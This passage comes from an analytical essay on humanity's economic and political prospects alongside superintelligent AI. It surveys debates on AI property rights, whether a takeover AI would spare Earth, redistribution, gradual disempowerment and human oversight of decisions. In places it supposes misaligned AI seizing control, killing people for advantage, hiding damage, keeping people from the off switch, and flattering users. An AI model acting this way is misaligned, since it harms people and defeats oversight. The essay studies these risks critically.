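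Fraud and bad bargains are harder to deal with. Salib and Goldstein note that most American states let children cancel their contracts, because children with full contract rights would probably harm themselves by agreeing to foolish deals. They give this as a reason to delay granting AIs such rights until AIs are competent enough to use them, since a customer recently talked one company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. In deals with a superintelligence, people would be in the children's position. A law letting them cancel any deal with an AI within, say, a year would protect them from many tricks, but an AI would then pay them less for anything they sold, or refuse to deal with them.

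Equal protection of property also does nothing for people who own none. Growiec and colleagues report that American ownership is already unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. A coefficient of 0 means everyone owns the same amount, and 1 means one person owns everything. If wages disappeared, people would need existing savings to retire comfortably in Hanson's country.

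### When the protection would hold

Shared law seems most likely to protect people if no AI, or group of AIs acting together, can defeat all the others. Having many AIs doesn't ensure this. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one system might have identical goals and coordinate so well that they act as a single decision-maker. Such a group would not need property law among its members. AIs would need such rules only if they had different goals and were similar enough in strength.

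AIs would also have to enforce those rules. People may be able to impose sanctions at first, as in Thompson's game, but they can't count on doing so once AIs are much stronger. AI courts and police would then have to act against an AI that robbed a person, even when the victim had nothing to offer them. They might do so if ignoring the theft would also put AIs' property at risk, which requires that the law not clearly distinguish human property from AI property.

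That last requirement conflicts with some of the other ways of protecting people. Reserving land and energy for human use, as Smith suggests, would show which property belonged to people, and a right to cancel contracts with AIs would show which contracts were theirs. If people's wealth were mixed in with that of the AIs, it would be harder to steal, but the AIs could more easily outbid and outwit them.

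## Would a superintelligence leave people a small share for nothing?

People with nothing to sell and no way to enforce their property rights might still survive if a superintelligence gave up almost nothing by leaving them alone. Some argue hopefully that the solar system is so vast that a superintelligence could use the rest of it and never need Earth. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to answer this argument, which he attributes to "e/accs" (effective accelerationists), who want faster AI development.

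### The price of Earth's sunlight

Suppose the AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that captures all its light. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, about 6.4 million metres. The share of sunlight that the AI would give up is therefore

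πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Keeping people alive without the rest of nature could cost far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take more than that, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them.

Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the billionaire in his Oreo example. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he won't send you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. An agent won't give up even a small amount without a reason.

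Arnault could afford a $77 cookie, but Yudkowsky says that whether he buys one depends almost entirely on whether he wants it. Even if Arnault bought things at random for $77 each, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, far fewer than the number of possible purchases.

Readers commenting on Yudkowsky's essay point out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, over a million times $77, so it would have been right to predict that he would spare something for the less fortunate. Another reader recalls that an earlier version used Bill Gates and answered this objection by saying that Gates gives away a lot of money, but for purposes he has chosen, which don't include you. The comparison is therefore evidence against the claim that wealth alone would make an AI generous. It doesn't show that an AI wouldn't want to keep people alive, and Yudkowsky argues for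 that separately.

Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It*, similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI would both collect sunlight and burn Earth's living things as fuel, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect. As I recall, Soares estimates that the living matter on a square metre holds about ten times the energy that a day's sunlight delivers to the same area. By that figure, burning everything alive would yield as much energy as a finished Dyson shell collects in less than a hundredth of a second. The fuel would therefore matter mainly to an AI that was in a hurry and hadn't yet built the shell.

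### If the AI's industry starts on Earth

A new superintelligence would probably have its first factories on Earth, and the fastest way to expand them might make the planet uninhabitable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments, considers this a more plausible danger than the loss of sunlight. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year.

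Delay would lose the AI a lot in absolute terms, because the universe is expanding. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi quotes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach. A month's delay would put a quarter of a galaxy out of reach, or perhaps 25 billion stars, while the sunlight reaching Earth is a tiny part of one star's output. But three galaxies are only about 1 part in 5 billion of what the AI could reach. Matolcsi thinks a year's delay might lose it up to 1 part in 100 million if other civilisations were expanding towards us.

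| What the AI gives up | Share of its resources | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, if it has only the solar system | 4.5 in 10 billion | $77 |
| Energy for 8 billion human bodies, if it has only the solar system | 2 in a million billion | less than a tenth of a cent |
| One month, if it can expand through the universe | 1 in 60 billion | about $3 |
| One year, if it can expand through the universe | 1 in 5 billion | $34 |
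| One year, with other civilisations expanding too | up to 1 in 100 million | up to $1,700 |

An AI would give up little by protecting people only if it were patient and had no rival nearby. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month and then divide the available resources in proportion to size. If one of them pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half as large as the other and gets a third of the resources instead of half, a loss of a sixth of the total. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

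### The risk of a second superintelligence

Soares also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if the people themselves did not. He thinks it would be easier for the first superintelligence to kill them than to monitor everyone closely enough to prevent this, or to build infrastructure that could withstand whatever they made.

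Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make the danger negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, suggests assigning several superintelligent police to each person. He says they wouldn't use much energy compared with human bodies. Even if they used 100 times as much as human bodies do, the total would be about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

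Both replies are about an AI that already controls a great deal. A newer AI might have too few machines to guard everyone, and Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win. But a new AI may still need people to run its power stations, which would give it a reason to restrain them without killing them. The danger would be greatest if the AI stopped needing people before it could guard them easily.

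### How little concern would be enough

If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI that values their survival at even slightly more than that would spare them. Christiano puts the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting nature and on honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano thinks AIs will probably have messy preferences too, and that there are many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it.

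Soares answers that he was describing an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as making it share human values altogether. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans. But it might satisfy that concern by building an improved imitation of them, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

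This is a serious objection, because a preference for "happy humans" need not protect the humans who already exist. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay adds that an AI might care about people a little, but not enough to keep them alive. It might be willing to pay a dollar for your survival, but your habitat could cost more than that once its industry had used up the free air and farmland. But Christiano's estimate already includes the resources needed to keep Earth livable, and it is still tiny. So the disagreement is mostly about what the AI would want. Human generosity is a limited guide to that, because humans are only one example of a mind, and the evolution that shaped them is very different from the process that shapes an AI.

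In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the chance that a small motive would lead misaligned AIs to keep people alive after taking control. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to do so, either because they cared about people or because someone else paid them. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%, for instance because the AIs were impatient or locked in an industrial race. Together, these estimates give a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough.

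Greenblatt still expects about half of all living people to die after such a takeover, and puts the chance of extinction at around 25%. One reason is that slight concern for humans gives them very little protection while the AIs are fighting for control. An AI that values human survival at a billionth of everything it hopes to gain would kill everyone if that raised its chance of winning by more than one in a billion. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One reader who accepts the structure of his argument puts the chance that AIs would have even a small motive to spare people at no more than 10 to 15%.

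### Worth keeping for study

Shulman mentions science as another reason to keep people. A superintelligence might want to know how intelligent species develop, especially if it expected to meet others, and humanity would be the only example it had.

An AI that wanted to study humans might not need many of them alive, though. It could keep a small population, or scan everyone's brain and store the data. It would also have less reason to keep people alive once it had learned what it wanted.

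### Bargains with other powers

An AI stronger than everyone on Earth might still meet a stronger party elsewhere. One of Yudkowsky's readers asks whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. Similarly, an AI could spare humanity, while giving up little, to show other AIs that it doesn't betray those who helped it. Another reader objects that people would be like a program that cooperates whatever anyone does to it, so other AIs might not think worse of an AI for exploiting people.

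Aliens might also pay for human survival. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens who wanted to revive us, but he doesn't count this as the AI leaving us alone. Even kind aliens might prefer to spend the money on other beings. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes says that aliens would pay only if enough of them minded the loss of humans in particular and didn't feel that a trillion other happy beings made up for it.

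Greenblatt counts acausal trade among the possible motives for sparing people. In acausal trade, parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Soares says one version of the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

### Suspecting a test

Matolcsi sets out a more concrete bargain. If a civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, that civilisation could run many simulations of societies about to build AI, realistic enough that a young AI couldn't tell them from the real world. An AI that took over its simulated world but spared the people would receive ten real planets, while one that harmed them would get, at best, a computer to run on.

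An AI that takes over the real Earth can't be sure it isn't in such a test. Let q be the probability it assigns to that. If sparing people costs it one planet in reality and earns it ten in a test, it should spare them when

10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11

so a suspicion of just over 9% is enough. A costlier delay would require a larger reward. The AI would also have to commit itself to protecting people before it became clever enough to work out whether the test was real.

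Matolcsi reports several objections from Soares. Humanity's chances of success may be so low that almost no successful versions of it exist to give the reward. If success needed 75 coin tosses to come up heads, its probability would be about 1 in 4 × 10^22, and the few successful versions could hardly spare one star for those that failed. Soares also expects the successful versions to have better uses for their planets, and he sees no reason why whoever ran a simulation would reward kindness to humans rather than something else.

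Matolcsi answers that civilisations that succeed could run more simulations if success is rare. He adds that the relevant chance is that of any civilisation roughly like ours succeeding, which need not be nearly so low. He promises to fund such simulations himself if he ever can. But a civilisation that had already succeeded would gain nothing for itself by running them, so the AI must believe that someone would keep this promise anyway. Matolcsi also accepts that an AI might dismiss the whole idea, or kill many people while taking over. The bargain could work, but it depends on guesses about civilisations that neither people nor the AI can observe.

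### What being spared would mean

If a superintelligence spared people, the way they lived could vary widely. The AI in Matolcsi's proposal would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from destroying themselves or building a dangerous AI. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Running them as software might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources.

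A small share could also be generous. By Ord's figures, a billionth of the reachable universe is about 15 galaxies. Shulman thinks people who received a small share needn't be confined to the solar system or to primitive technology. Soares thinks it's unlikely that people would survive but stay confined in this way. He cares most about the rest of the universe, which people would have lost either way.

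Even 15 galaxies would be an allowance from the AI. One of Yudkowsky's readers says that if AIs chose to stay involved in human affairs, people would be "pets at best", free in their private lives but with no influence on where civilisation went. They could trade among themselves and elect governments to run their own settlements, but they couldn't earn a larger allowance from an AI that wanted nothing they made. They also couldn't stop it from halving the allowance, since it wouldn't need their taxes or work and they couldn't vote it out.

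## If AI stays under human ownership, do ordinary people keep economic and political power?

If AI systems obey their owners, each person's share of the income depends on who owns the machines and what governments do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become much richer even if wages fall below subsistence. They argue that people can also live on investments, rent, pensions and benefits. The three run Mechanize, which works on automating jobs and advertises for engineers at the end of the essay, so they have a commercial interest in a reassuring answer.

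### Living without wages

Their main precedent is child labour. Farm families once needed their children to help from about age five. Machines made families rich enough to manage without that work, and governments then built schools and outlawed most child labour. Rich countries have also spent more on people who don't work, with social spending rising from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35% now.

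Barnett and colleagues compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and only citizens can claim most state benefits. Qatari citizens can retire at 50, on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. Humans would be like those citizens, with thousands of robots working for each person. The example shows that a small group can live very well on what others produce. But Qatar is ruled by an emir, and its citizens have little say in how he governs, so they have much more economic than political power.

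Barnett and colleagues calculate that if full automation multiplied American output by ten and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could pay more than $150,000 a year to every adult. Their arithmetic is sound, since payments to about 270 million adults would total roughly $40 trillion a year, or 13% of an economy ten times today's size. But most federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages, so revenue would rise in proportion only if Congress moved most of the tax burden onto capital.

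Barnett and colleagues doubt that rich people could prevent this. They say that campaign spending has little effect on how people vote, and that if the rich controlled politics, they would long ago have abolished progressive income tax and cut the welfare programmes that now dominate government budgets. This is good evidence that the rich don't get everything they want today, but weaker evidence about a time when neither the rich nor the government needs employees, taxpayers or soldiers.

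### Who owns the machines

Most families in rich democracies own something, usually a house or a pension. Barnett and colleagues think even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement, but they concede that people who own almost nothing might starve without support.

America's Gini coefficient is 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for public shares. Those are the values you would get if a quarter of people split all the wealth equally and less than a tenth split all the public shares equally. For income before redistribution, Growiec and colleagues give a coefficient of only 0.42, which is what you would get if 58% of people split all the income equally. Real ownership is less tidy than this, but if dividends replaced wages, income would be shared much less widely.

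Ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel observed in December 2025 that Americans couldn't invest directly in xAI through their workplace pension accounts, but the sultan of Oman could invest in it. Ordinary savers can buy shares if a company later lists on the stock market, but by then private investors have already gained from its early growth.

People who do own shares could still fall behind owners who reinvest all their returns if they had to live on theirs. Suppose capital returns 20% a year and an owner spends 5% of their wealth each year. Their wealth grows by 15% a year, so $100,000 becomes about $1.6 million after 20 years. That is only 43% of the $3.8 million they would have had if they had reinvested everything.

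| Share of wealth spent each year | Growth in wealth over 20 years | Wealth compared with full reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38-fold | 98% |
| 5% | 16-fold | 43% |
| 10% | 7-fold | 18% |
| 20% | None | 3% |

A family that has $200,000 and needs $40,000 a year to live on is in the bottom row, because it spends its whole return and never gets richer. Someone with $1 billion can spend $1 million a year and still be in the top row. Falling behind need not hurt the family's standard of living, unless richer owners bid up the price of land and energy. But it does reduce the family's influence, because buying a newspaper or financing a political campaign depends on having more money than others who want to do the same.

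In Patel's summary, he and Trammell forecast that the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors" would end up controlling all the galaxies. Upheavals have broken up many large fortunes in the past, but Trammell and Patel suggest that this might stop if AI made the world more stable, or let people keep control of wealth they had passed on to their descendants.

Companies would also need ordinary people's savings less. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* describes a point called automation breakaway, after which automation pays for its own expansion. Suppose companies want to invest 30 a year and have 20 in profits to reinvest. They need another 10 from savers, many of whom are workers with pensions and bank deposits. If profits later rise to 60 and companies want to invest 50, they no longer need the savers. The paper treats this as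 separate from whether machines can do all the work, so workers could lose their importance as investors before or after they lose their jobs.

### Sharing the income from capital

Governments could share out capital, or the income from it, without waiting for savings to spread. Growiec and colleagues survey the main proposals and ask which would still reduce inequality as AI advanced. In their model, production needs physical capital, such as chips and robots, and instructions for using it, which can come from people or AI. Most income eventually goes to whichever is scarce.

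| Scenario | Who receives the income in the long run | What redistribution can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Workers and owners of capital | Inequality rises and then falls back even without new policies, though sharing capital or taxing it would lower it further |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | Workers and owners of capital, perhaps after a longer period of high inequality | Much the same |
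| AI can do every essential task | Owners of physical capital | Only policies that reach capital or the income from it have a large and lasting effect |
| AIs keep their own earnings | Increasingly the AIs | People can share out only what they still own or can tax |
| AI takes over | Whoever the AI chooses | Nothing |

Once AI can do every essential task, software is plentiful because anyone with a spare chip can run another copy, while chips and robots are scarce. For this reason, Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies usually measure and charge for use, would reduce inequality less than any other policy they considered. The tax might work well at first, because so few people own AI companies, but it would fall on a shrinking share of income.

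*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, urges governments to pass one soon, before they lose their reason to care about citizens' needs. A government could do this and still accept the survey's finding if it taxed tokens for a few years and later switched to taxing chips and robots. But by the paper's argument, the government would have less reason to make the switch by then.

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, can be funded by a tax on capital. Suppose Ann owns all the capital, which earns $100,000 a year, and Ben owns none. A 40% tax on that income, shared equally, leaves Ann with $80,000 and Ben with $20,000. If capital income then grows tenfold and the payment stays at $20,000, Ben's share of all income falls from 20% to 2%. If the payment grows with capital income, he gets $200,000 and his share stays at 20%.

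Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, which would give Ben a right to part of the income from capital instead of a payment out of taxes. His income would then grow along with Ann's without anyone having to adjust it. Under the tax, Ann still owns all the capital, so she has a reason to move it abroad, understate its value or lobby for Ben's payment to grow more slowly than her profits. Universal basic capital would need rules to stop Ben from selling his shares, or Ann might end up owning everything again.

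Shares can also carry votes on how a company is run. If Ben cast his own votes, he would have some control over the machines as well as an income from them. If a public fund voted on his behalf, he would be like the child whose trustees make all the decisions.

Capital can leave a country more easily than workers can, so most of these policies would work better if governments cooperated. One proposal in the survey bases each company's contribution on its sales within the country, wherever it keeps its machines. Another, from the AI Futures Project, would cap the production of robots and compute, sell permits to build them, and pay everyone a dividend from the proceeds. Companies would find this harder to avoid because they would pay before building anything. Land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so taxing them wouldn't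 raise enough unless they became much more valuable.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that this depends partly on who really bears the cost of such a tax and whether countries can coordinate.

People in countries that own little AI could do worst. Poor countries have usually caught up by importing machines and know-how that made their workers more productive, and full automation would remove this opportunity. In Growiec and colleagues' equations, profits that go to foreign owners have the same effect on inequality within a country as profits that an independent AI keeps. Barnett and colleagues are most confident about citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

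### When a state no longer needs its people

People who live on government payments depend on the government to keep making them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and markets have served people fairly well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People also control these institutions directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but automation removes the influence that comes from being needed, even if no law changes.

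Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers. If half of them refuse to pay, it loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies later supply 95% and workers 5%, the same tax revolt costs the government only 2.5% of its revenue. A robot army would weaken people's position in a similar way, because the government would no longer have to offer them anything in return for military service.

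Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but have a shrinking share of influence, like the owner who spends 5% a year. Under absolute disempowerment, they can no longer be sure of getting what they need, perhaps because they can't afford land or the state has stopped paying them. A society could go through the first without reaching the second, but people with little relative influence would find the second harder to prevent.

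Ordinary people's losses of power in the economy, the state and culture can also reinforce one another. If AI companies earn most of the money, they can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on them for revenue has a reason to write the laws they want. AI systems might also produce most of the news and entertainment and provide much of people's companionship. If these systems encouraged people to see human control as slow and inefficient, voters might object less when the government handed more of its work to AI, and the companies would then earn still more.

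A loop like this doesn't have to end in people losing everything. Suppose each point of economic influence that people lose also takes away *a* points of political influence, and each point of political influence they lose takes away *b* points of economic influence. If automation directly removes 10 points of economic influence, the total economic loss is

10/(1 − ab)

People lose about 13 points if *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and about 53 if both are 0.9. If the product of *a* and *b* is 1 or more, the loss grows until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and both could change over time. People also start with money, votes and cultural influence, and can use each to defend the others, which would keep *a* and *b* low.

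Redistribution protects people's incomes but makes them more dependent on the state. People who live on state payments and have no skills they can sell can't earn a replacement income if the payments stop. Kulveit and colleagues therefore worry that taxing AI to support citizens solves an economic problem by relying on a government that has less reason to listen to those citizens.

### The comparison with oil states

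*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) similarly argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can remove them from power. A government that taxes workers gains by building schools, since educated workers earn more, but a government that lives on revenue from AI gains nothing from this and may let the schools decay.

They draw a comparison with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, despite the country's estimated $24 trillion worth of minerals. Economists call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly the "resource curse".

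*Position* overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine themselves quote research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that shows how well Oman has done. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Autocrats ruled both countries, so neither oil nor dictatorship explains the difference.

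Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who feared revolt placated their people with public services. Oman's sultan began expanding these services while he was fighting a rebellion in the south of the country. This supports Drago and Laine's view that rulers respond to threats, but it also shows that people can get schools and hospitals from a state that doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They add that a ruler can always take back what he granted out of fear.

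Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Krugman calls it a "familiar though controversial proposition". In 2008, Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued that earlier studies had confused cause and effect. Those studies measured resource exports as a share of the economy. That share is high in badly run countries because few other industries survive there. When Brunnschweiler and Bulte instead measured the value of resources in the ground, they found that countries with richer deposits tended to grow faster.

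The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that relying more on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did hold back democracy from the 1970s onwards, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, oil harms democracy only when rulers control the money from it.

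Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it puts its oil profits into a public investment fund. The fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that a falling labour share could raise wages in all twelve industrial economies it studies, but warns of political dangers if workers own little of the capital. The paper cites Norway as a country where such a fund plausibly benefits most citizens. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

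This is encouraging for rich democracies, which would already have working courts and elections when AI arrived. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norwegians still work, pay tax and serve in the army. Norway therefore shows only that good institutions can manage a windfall while the state still needs its people. Its oil fund is also too small to replace wages. If the government spent 3% of the fund a year, each person would get about $9,000. Paying everyone $40,000 at that rate would require a fund of $1.3 million per person.

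The comparison with oil may be too gloomy, because oil money often goes straight to the government, while income from AI would go first to companies and landowners, and perhaps to millions of shareholders. A government that has to tax many owners still has to bargain with them. But the comparison may also be too hopeful. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

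### Votes, courts and AI representatives

One objection is that people's votes and legal rights don't depend on their productivity. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and courts enforce the rights of people who have never worked. Barnett and colleagues point out that as countries have grown richer, they have spent more on elderly and disabled people.

Being needed by the state probably helped people win political rights, but it was not the only reason they got them. Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 in 1918, after a war in which it had conscripted millions of them. But New Zealand let women vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, and many countries have kept extending rights to people who bring the state no money. It is also harder for a government to abolish a right that everyone already has than to refuse a new one.

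A vote matters only if officials, police and soldiers respect the result. Today, a president who lost an election and tried to stay in office would need thousands of people to help him, and many would refuse. If AI systems did those people's jobs and obeyed every order from his office, he could stay in power despite losing. But AI systems that refused to help him break the law would protect the election better than frightened officials might.

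*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, adds that obedient AI could make citizens more powerful, because everyone could have an AI that represented their political interests. It might read a 2,000-page bill overnight, tell its owner that a clause on page 1,400 would halve her pension, find 40,000 other people in the same position and help them organise. Few people could afford such a representative today. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates as a possible remedy.

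A good AI representative would help people use the power they have, but couldn't replace the power they lose when nobody needs their work. It could tell them exactly how the government was neglecting them, but they would have nothing to withhold except their votes. They would also have to trust the company that supplied it. If that company paid most of the country's taxes, they might wonder whether its AI would advise them honestly about a bill to tax AI companies.

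The notes also give reasons to doubt economic disempowerment. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to people, and competition gives nobody a reason to let AIs keep what they earn. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the profits. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. If AIs remain obedient, this is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its wealth. But it offers little reassurance to people who own no shares, and the notes themselves predict that economic power would become highly concentrated.

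They make a similar argument about culture. Even if AIs produced most of what people read and watched, people with money would decide what to pay for. Those who let AI flatter or addict them would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. But what people want depends partly on what they have already read and watched, so whoever produces most of it can also change demand. Social media companies already make money from habits that many of their users regret.

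Legal owners may also have less control than they appear to. The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. A title can long outlast the power that once went with it. Shareholders could similarly own an AI company on paper while its managers, or the AIs that advised them, made all the important decisions. British kings lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, however, so their history doesn't show that people would lose power without noticing.

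### Power in a few hands

With obedient AI, it is easier to see how most people could lose power than how everyone could. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the dozens of people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The author guesses that a future in which developers succeed in making AI do what they intend, but all humans still lose power, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

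The notes also describe how everyone might still lose power. Suppose about 20 companies develop leading AI systems and hundreds more sell products based on them. Customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies selling more truthful ones lose business. People start to say it is fine for AIs to spend some resources on their own goals, because this excuses what people are already doing. Cautious people start fewer AI companies, and their share of wealth shrinks. The author finds this scenario more convincing than expected, but it requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned, even though they don't seek power.

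Leaders might also knowingly give up long-term power. A company head could accept a century of wealth and influence in return for letting AI run everything afterwards. Rivals who refused might lose to those who accepted. But a small group of leaders could probably foresee this and agree to prevent it, unless they distrusted one another as much as rival governments often do.

A few people could gain control deliberately, for example by using robot soldiers to carry out a coup. Coups have always needed people who were willing to seize the television station and arrest ministers, and some have failed because soldiers changed sides. A commander whose machines obeyed only him wouldn't have this problem. Control could also become concentrated without anyone planning it. Wages could disappear while ownership stayed concentrated and governments became more responsive to the companies that financed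 them, until a small number of owners and officials made all the important decisions. According to the notes, a coup is more worrying because it would concentrate power more completely.

Definitions of disempowerment can leave out this danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing all meaningful influence over its long-term future, with no realistic way to regain it. They add that disempowered people could survive and even prosper, and that handing decisions to AI doesn't count as disempowerment while people can still reverse the arrangement. If ten people ruled the world through obedient AI, humanity would not be disempowered in this sense, because some humans would still be in charge, but the practical effect might be the same for nearly everyone else.

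Making AI more obedient could even increase the danger that ordinary people lose power. An AI that does whatever its owner wants won't seize power for itself, but it also replaces employees and soldiers who might have refused the owner's orders. A government could require police and military AI systems to refuse illegal orders, including those from the head of government, and let courts and opposition parties inspect the systems. It would then have to decide who could change them, since anyone able to do so would have the power the rule was meant to limit.

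The notes suggest leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand the problem better and have AI to help them. A coup, by contrast, could succeed before anyone had time to respond, which is a good reason to deal with coups first. But voters who wanted shares in the machine economy could get them more easily while companies still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers. Afterwards, they would only have to defend what they already owned.

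## Can people remain decision-makers alongside much faster and abler systems?

People could keep their votes, shares and job titles and still decide nothing, if they simply approved whatever machines proposed. How likely this is depends partly on which decisions people try to keep, because some take far more time and skill than others.

Suppose a riverside town asks a superintelligence to stop its floods. The residents could take part in four ways.

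| Role | What people would do in the town | What they could add |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Decide how much to give up to save the old houses by the river | Knowledge of what people want |
| Choosing between options | Pick a flood wall, a restored marsh or new homes for 200 families | Legitimacy, which means that people accept someone's right to decide |
| Approving each act | Sign every contract and every change to the floodgates | Someone to hold responsible |
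| Stopping or reversing | Halt the work, or undo it if it goes wrong | A check on a misaligned AI |

Setting goals takes the least technical skill. Residents don't need to understand hydraulics to know they would rather have wet cellars every spring than leave the street they grew up in. A superintelligence might eventually predict such preferences better than the residents could describe them. But people often work out what they want by arguing about it, and they would lose that chance to change their minds if a prediction replaced the town's vote. An AI that was very good at persuasion could also change what the residents wanted before they voted.

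A town council may have no special talent for choosing between flood defences. The families who have to move may still accept its decision, because they could speak at the meeting and can vote the council out. However, whoever prepares the options does much of the choosing. If an AI considers 1,000 workable plans and shows the council three, the council has no say over the other 997, and it relies on the AI to predict what each of the three would do.

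An engineer who approves each step a system takes can lose her licence if she is careless, and anyone harmed has somebody to sue. That liability makes the work safer only if she could have spotted the problem. If she signs 500 changes a day that she can't evaluate, she is only there to take the blame, and punishing her won't make the next change safer.

Stopping the work is easier than approving it, since anyone can notice water in the streets without knowing how to build a better floodgate. But people have to see the damage while they can still do something about it. That is possible with a floodgate they can reopen in minutes, but not with a street of old houses that is already gone. A misaligned AI might also hide the damage or keep people away from the off switch.

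### Do people improve an AI's decisions?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text.

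A human reviewer can make an AI system's decisions worse overall. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions correct. A reviewer catches half of its 10 mistakes, which adds 5 correct decisions, but wrongly overrules 10% of the 90 correct ones, which removes 9 and leaves 86. To improve the result, the reviewer would have to overrule fewer than about 5.6% of the correct decisions. If the AI got 99 of 100 correct and the reviewer still caught half of its mistakes, the limit would be about 0.5%.

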